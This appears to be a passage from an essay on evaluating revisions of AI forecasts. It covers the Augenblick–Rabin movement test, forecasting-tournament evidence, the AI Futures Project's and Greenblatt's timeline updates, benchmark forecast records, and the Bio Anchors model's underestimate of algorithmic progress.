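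Even before any question resolves, a forecaster's revisions can show signs of chasing the news. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test based on the idea that people who change their minds for good reasons should on average become more certain. For a probability p, the test defines uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For someone who follows Bayes' theorem, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

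Suppose a forecaster's probability for some event goes from 30% to 50%, down to 35% and then up to 60%. Movement is 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.25² = 0.125. Uncertainty rises by 0.03, from 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the forecaster is less sure after three revisions than at the start.

The proof takes one line of algebra. When a forecast moves from p to q, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty equals

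(2p − 1)(p − q)

A rational forecaster's next probability must on average equal the current one, so p − q averages zero, and so does the whole expression. The expression is positive whenever a forecast above 50% falls or one below 50% rises. In the example, the steps contribute 0.08, 0 and 0.075. Excess movement is therefore a tendency to drift back towards 50%, which happens when people repeatedly forget earlier evidence as new evidence arrives.

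Even a perfectly rational person can produce a sequence of estimates that moves more than uncertainty falls. In Augenblick and Rabin's example, someone watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance of two heads. If the coins land heads and then tails, the estimate goes from 25% to 50% to 0%. Movement is 0.31, but uncertainty falls by only 0.19. Across the four possible results, average movement equals the fall in uncertainty, 0.19. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only on data with a total movement of at least 3, which would take 24 sequences like the earlier one from 30% to 60%.

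The test catches overreaction much better than it catches neglect of new evidence. A forecaster who says 30% to everything, and is right about the overall rate, passes without reading any news. Checking whether events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time can miss overreaction, because a forecaster who reports only what the latest signal implies can be well calibrated even if their forecasts swing widely. A good record therefore needs low Brier scores as well as a reasonable amount of movement.

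Many AI forecasts are dates or scores instead of probabilities, and the test works for these only if the forecaster also publishes a range. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however jumpy, could come from a rational person if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. A range indicates the forecast's variance (the square of the typical error), and a rational forecaster's expected squared movement must equal the expected fall in that variance.

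The running forecast passes this check by construction. METR's report raised it by 3.7 points and widened its typical error from 6.8 points to 7.3. Without such a report, the forecast would have fallen by 1.4 points and its typical error would have narrowed to 6.0. The first case had a probability of 27.5% and the second 72.5%, so the expected squared movement and the expected fall in variance are both 5.1. A single revision can therefore leave a forecaster less certain without being a mistake, but it is suspicious if most revisions do so.

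Real forecasters do change their forecasts too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who made 593,218 forecasts of 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. The tendency was a stable trait among people who forecast more often than average, with a correlation of 0.71 between their excess movement in one half of the year and the other. Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, had an excess of only about 5%.

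*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A forecaster with this habit would revise too much after every new benchmark score and too little after a result like METR's.

### Small steps and frequent ones

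The best evidence on how good forecasters revise comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 participants who had each revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. Most of the 481 questions were open for a few months. To avoid judging people's habits and accuracy on the same data, the researchers repeatedly split each person's questions at random, measured how the person revised in one half and scored the forecasts in the other.

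They then divided the forecasters at the medians, which were 1.6 forecasts per question and 19 percentage points per revision.

| Style of revising | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |

People who made small revisions tended to be more accurate because their first forecasts were better, which left them less to correct. People who revised often also tended to be more accurate. They started no better than anyone else but improved as the questions went on, and they clicked on more news links. People who re-entered the same number tended to be slightly less accurate.

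A forecaster can't get these results just by making every revision smaller. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with all revisions 30% smaller, final scores worsened by up to 4%. Making the revisions 20 to 30% larger improved scores by 0.3%. About 65% of participants would have scored better with larger revisions.

This can be compatible with the 20% excess movement that Augenblick and Rabin found in data from the same tournament, because a forecaster can revise too much along the way and still end up short of the truth. Atanasov and colleagues also applied the movement test and found that only the people who made small revisions had an appropriate amount of movement.

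How far this carries over to AI is uncertain. Most of the tournament's news came in small pieces, such as polls and economic data. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where large shifts are common, as in clinical trials, where data arrive in a few very informative steps. METR's November report was more like a trial result than a poll. A forecaster who moved 2 points just because good forecasters take small steps would have copied their habit without having the accuracy that justifies it.

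### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project has published more forecast revisions, with reasons, than most AI forecasters. In April 2025 it released the scenario AI 2027, along with a timelines model that predicted a superhuman coder, an AI better and faster than a company's best programmers, in 2027 or 2028. The scenario itself was not a median forecast. Eli Lifland's model gave a median of December 2028, and he set his own median later, at 2030, because he expected the model to contain mistakes.

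In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym published a long critique of the model. It criticized a curve, given a large share of the probability, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05 and the one after that 3.6. Infinitely many doublings then take only 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite within four years, whatever its starting value. When one reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The model also assigned no uncertainty to the 10%.

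The AI Futures Project paid the critic $500 and accepted several corrections. These corrections, along with others from another reader and the team itself, moved the median of Lifland's time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. But the team defended the accelerating curve, arguing that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, so the curve must steepen at some point if such an AI is possible. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show when the steepening begins or that 10% per doubling is the right amount.

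The critic thought people shouldn't base life decisions on such a model, and the team replied that the alternative is intuition alone. The size of the correction supports the critic's caution, because a reader in April 2025 would have needed a range of several years just to allow for errors in the code and assumptions.

In December 2025 a new model replaced the old one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the largest version of the change, a delay of about five years:

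| Reason | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI on research before full coding automation | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and research staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 of a year of the revision came from time horizons growing more slowly than predicted. Most of the rest came from changes in method, such as accounting for research ideas getting harder to find, which the old model had left out by mistake. Reading the December dates as a measure of that year's AI progress would therefore have been a mistake.

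Three months later the dates moved back. The medians below are for an Automated Coder, which would let a company do without human programmers.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April revision was based mostly on data. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's revised task suite, results for three new models and the rapid growth in revenue from Anthropic's coding agent. Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

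A simple extrapolation shows how much each change matters. If the 80% horizon starts at one hour, a working year has 2,000 hours and the doubling time is constant, the horizon reaches three years in 69 months at the old pace and 50 at the new one. Lowering the target to one year saves another 6 months. Most of the revision therefore came from the measured pace. But METR's new suite had changed the scale as well as adding data. If it widened the measured gap between weak and strong models, the target arguably needed to rise too, but Kokotajlo lowered it on the evidence of one model.

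He had at least said in December what would change his mind. Continued growth in time horizons, or revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026, would move his dates earlier, and revenue growing twofold or less would move them later. Both indicators then moved in the direction he had named, which makes it harder to dismiss his April revision as chasing the news.

Kokotajlo also wrote in December that he expected his next revision to be towards earlier dates, partly because of private information. A forecaster who expects to revise a probability or an average in a given direction should do so now. A median is different because likely small moves one way can balance a small chance of a large move the other way. Even so, his December median was probably too late a date unless it already allowed for the private information.

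Lifland's median went from 2030 to mid-2032 and back to January 2030 in sixteen months, though the milestone changed slightly. That looks like a waste of effort until one sees his range. In December he gave a 10% chance of arrival before mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2085. Moving the middle of such a wide distribution by two years is a small revision. (The much larger revision of November 2026 followed METR's report.)

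### Grading AI 2027

The team also compared its own scenario's predictions for 2025 with measured progress, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). In February 2026, they estimated that progress overall had been about 65% as fast as predicted. A note added in July, after more data had come in, raised the estimate to about 75% and called the analysis preliminary.

The scenario's accuracy varied a good deal between quantities. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion several months later than predicted. Compute grew mostly on pace, except that no company seemed to have done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's.

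The faulty tests that OpenAI later found in SWE-bench Verified may have contributed to the worst miss. But even if they capped scores at about 84%, the actual score was almost ten points lower than that.

For time horizons, the result depends on which prediction progress is compared with. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that progress was 1.04 times as fast as on a central path of the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve the team had published, which contained an error. The overall result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping related predictions gave 58 to 66% of the predicted pace, whereas counting each one separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

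The scenario goes from automated coding to superintelligence over the whole of 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that rise would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the 65% dates were too early because they expected growth in compute and staff to slow. Their adjusted dates were mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The grade is useful because the team wrote down the predictions in advance and published each result. It does not measure forecasting skill as a Brier score does, because the scenario gave no probabilities and the team chose which quantities to include and how to combine them. The April revision then cited the 65% as one of its reasons, alongside the time horizons that had helped produce it, so the two are not independent evidence.

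### Greenblatt after GPT-5

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research moved in the other direction in 2025. In January he gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, and 50% by the start of 2033. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, he lowered these to 15% and 45%. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains that he had thought a very fast year plausible, perhaps with 50% time horizons of eight hours by then. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, which was faster than the historical 210 days but much slower than such a year would have required.

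Greenblatt was right to lower his probability of full automation by 2029 from 25% to 15%, because progress in 2025 was not fast. A drop of that size implies that the year's evidence was about half as likely if full automation was coming by 2029 as if it was not. The smaller change for 2033 also makes sense. Greenblatt argued that steady progress in 2025 made it less likely that AI was about to hit a ceiling, which partly offset the evidence against short timelines.

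One reader asked whether Greenblatt was making too much of GPT-5, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run. If so, it would be weak evidence about the limits of the technology. The objection has some force, but Greenblatt's argument relied on a year of horizon data and on several large training runs, of which GPT-5 was only the latest.

He expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 3.5 hours on METR's revised suite, so at his pace horizons would reach a little over 7 hours by February 2026. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 that month, so progress was probably faster than he expected, though his figure is within METR's wide interval.

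By 2026 Greenblatt's estimate for the end of 2028, nearly the same deadline, was slightly under 30%. The sequence of 25, 15 and 30% has a movement of 0.03, and uncertainty rose by 0.02. These numbers are far too small to prove anything, though someone could cite them as a sign that he chases the news. His stated reasons are better evidence because they show which expectation failed each time.

### Forecasts of scores and forecasts of dates

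Forecasters of benchmark scores have a longer record. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid for a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted scores on four benchmarks. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to rise from about 7% to about 13% by June 2022. It reached 50%. They expected 57% on MMLU, and the best model reached 67.5%. But progress was slower than they expected on a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberately altered pictures.

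The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022 with a panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on short-term questions). Their benchmark forecasts were also too low. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' Brier score on the question is 1.91 and the experts' is 1.67, both close to the worst possible score of 2.

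Adding a few points to every benchmark forecast to correct for this would have backfired in 2025. Respondents to a forecasting survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but they reached only 81%. The same respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date users gave for the first general AI system moved later during 2025, even though benchmark scores kept rising. These users were becoming more cautious about AI, although the panel had already been too cautious.

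The two groups were forecasting different things. The panel forecast the benchmark score a model would reach by a given date. Metaculus forecasters estimate when a single system will pass four tests: a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human, a broad examination, a programming test, and the assembly of a model car by a robot from written instructions. The date depends on whichever test takes longest to pass. Once models can pass the examination and the programming test, higher scores on them don't bring the date closer, and disappointing progress in robotics can delay it.

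A median date can also move later without any bad news. Suppose the system has a 10% chance of arriving each year, which puts the median 6.6 years away. If a year passes and nothing arrives, the median is still 6.6 years away, so the forecast date is a year later even though no one's view of AI progress has changed. The small chance that the system would arrive during that year balances the likely delay, so steady drift in one direction is weak evidence of poor forecasting when the question asks for a date.

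The panel's errors can be measured because the questions have resolved, but nobody can score the movement of the Metaculus median until a system passes all four tests. The benchmark results are also the closer comparison for a forecast of the ECI record.

### The missing term in Bio Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published the Bio Anchors forecast, which put human-level AI in the 2050s. She estimated how much effective compute such an AI would need, mostly by comparison with the human brain and evolution, and when developers would have that much. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the forecast's assumptions, and those of a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson, with later estimates from Epoch AI.

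Cotra and Davidson came close on how fast companies would increase spending and how fast computing would get cheaper, but they didn't account for training runs getting longer. Cotra also expected algorithmic progress to make compute 30% more productive each year, while the later estimate was 200%.

| Growth per year | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8x | 3.6x |
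| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

The forecast for training compute is the total divided by the efficiency figure. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic efficiency accounts for about three quarters of the error. Over five years, effective compute grows about 600-fold at a rate of 3.6-fold a year, and about 140,000-fold at 10.7-fold a year.

Cotra's figure rested mainly on one study, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. That implies efficiency grew about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for a transformative AI because researchers can't optimise for it directly, as they can for a fixed test. Later research found that measured progress depends heavily on the task. Matching an old classifier was an easy task on which most of the quick gains had already been made, and there was much more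 left to improve at the frontier.

Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model. Critics mostly argued about the comparisons with brains and evolution, which mattered less because the extreme values roughly cancelled out. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

Human-level AI has not arrived, so the case against the 2050s forecast relies on current forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with the newer growth rates, and takes the agreement between that result and current opinion as a sign that the method was sound. But current opinion could also be wrong. The growth rates are a fairer test because they describe years that have already passed, although the figure for algorithmic efficiency is an estimate with a wide range.

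Cotra's model used a single value for algorithmic progress and gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as the present median. A range for that input would have made the problem visible in 2020. If the goal was twelve orders of magnitude away, roughly the distance the model had to cover, and growth stayed constant, reaching it would take about 22 years at Cotra's rates. Changing only the growth in algorithmic efficiency, from 1.3-fold to threefold a year, cuts that to 13 years. Correcting the growth in training compute as well saves only one more year.
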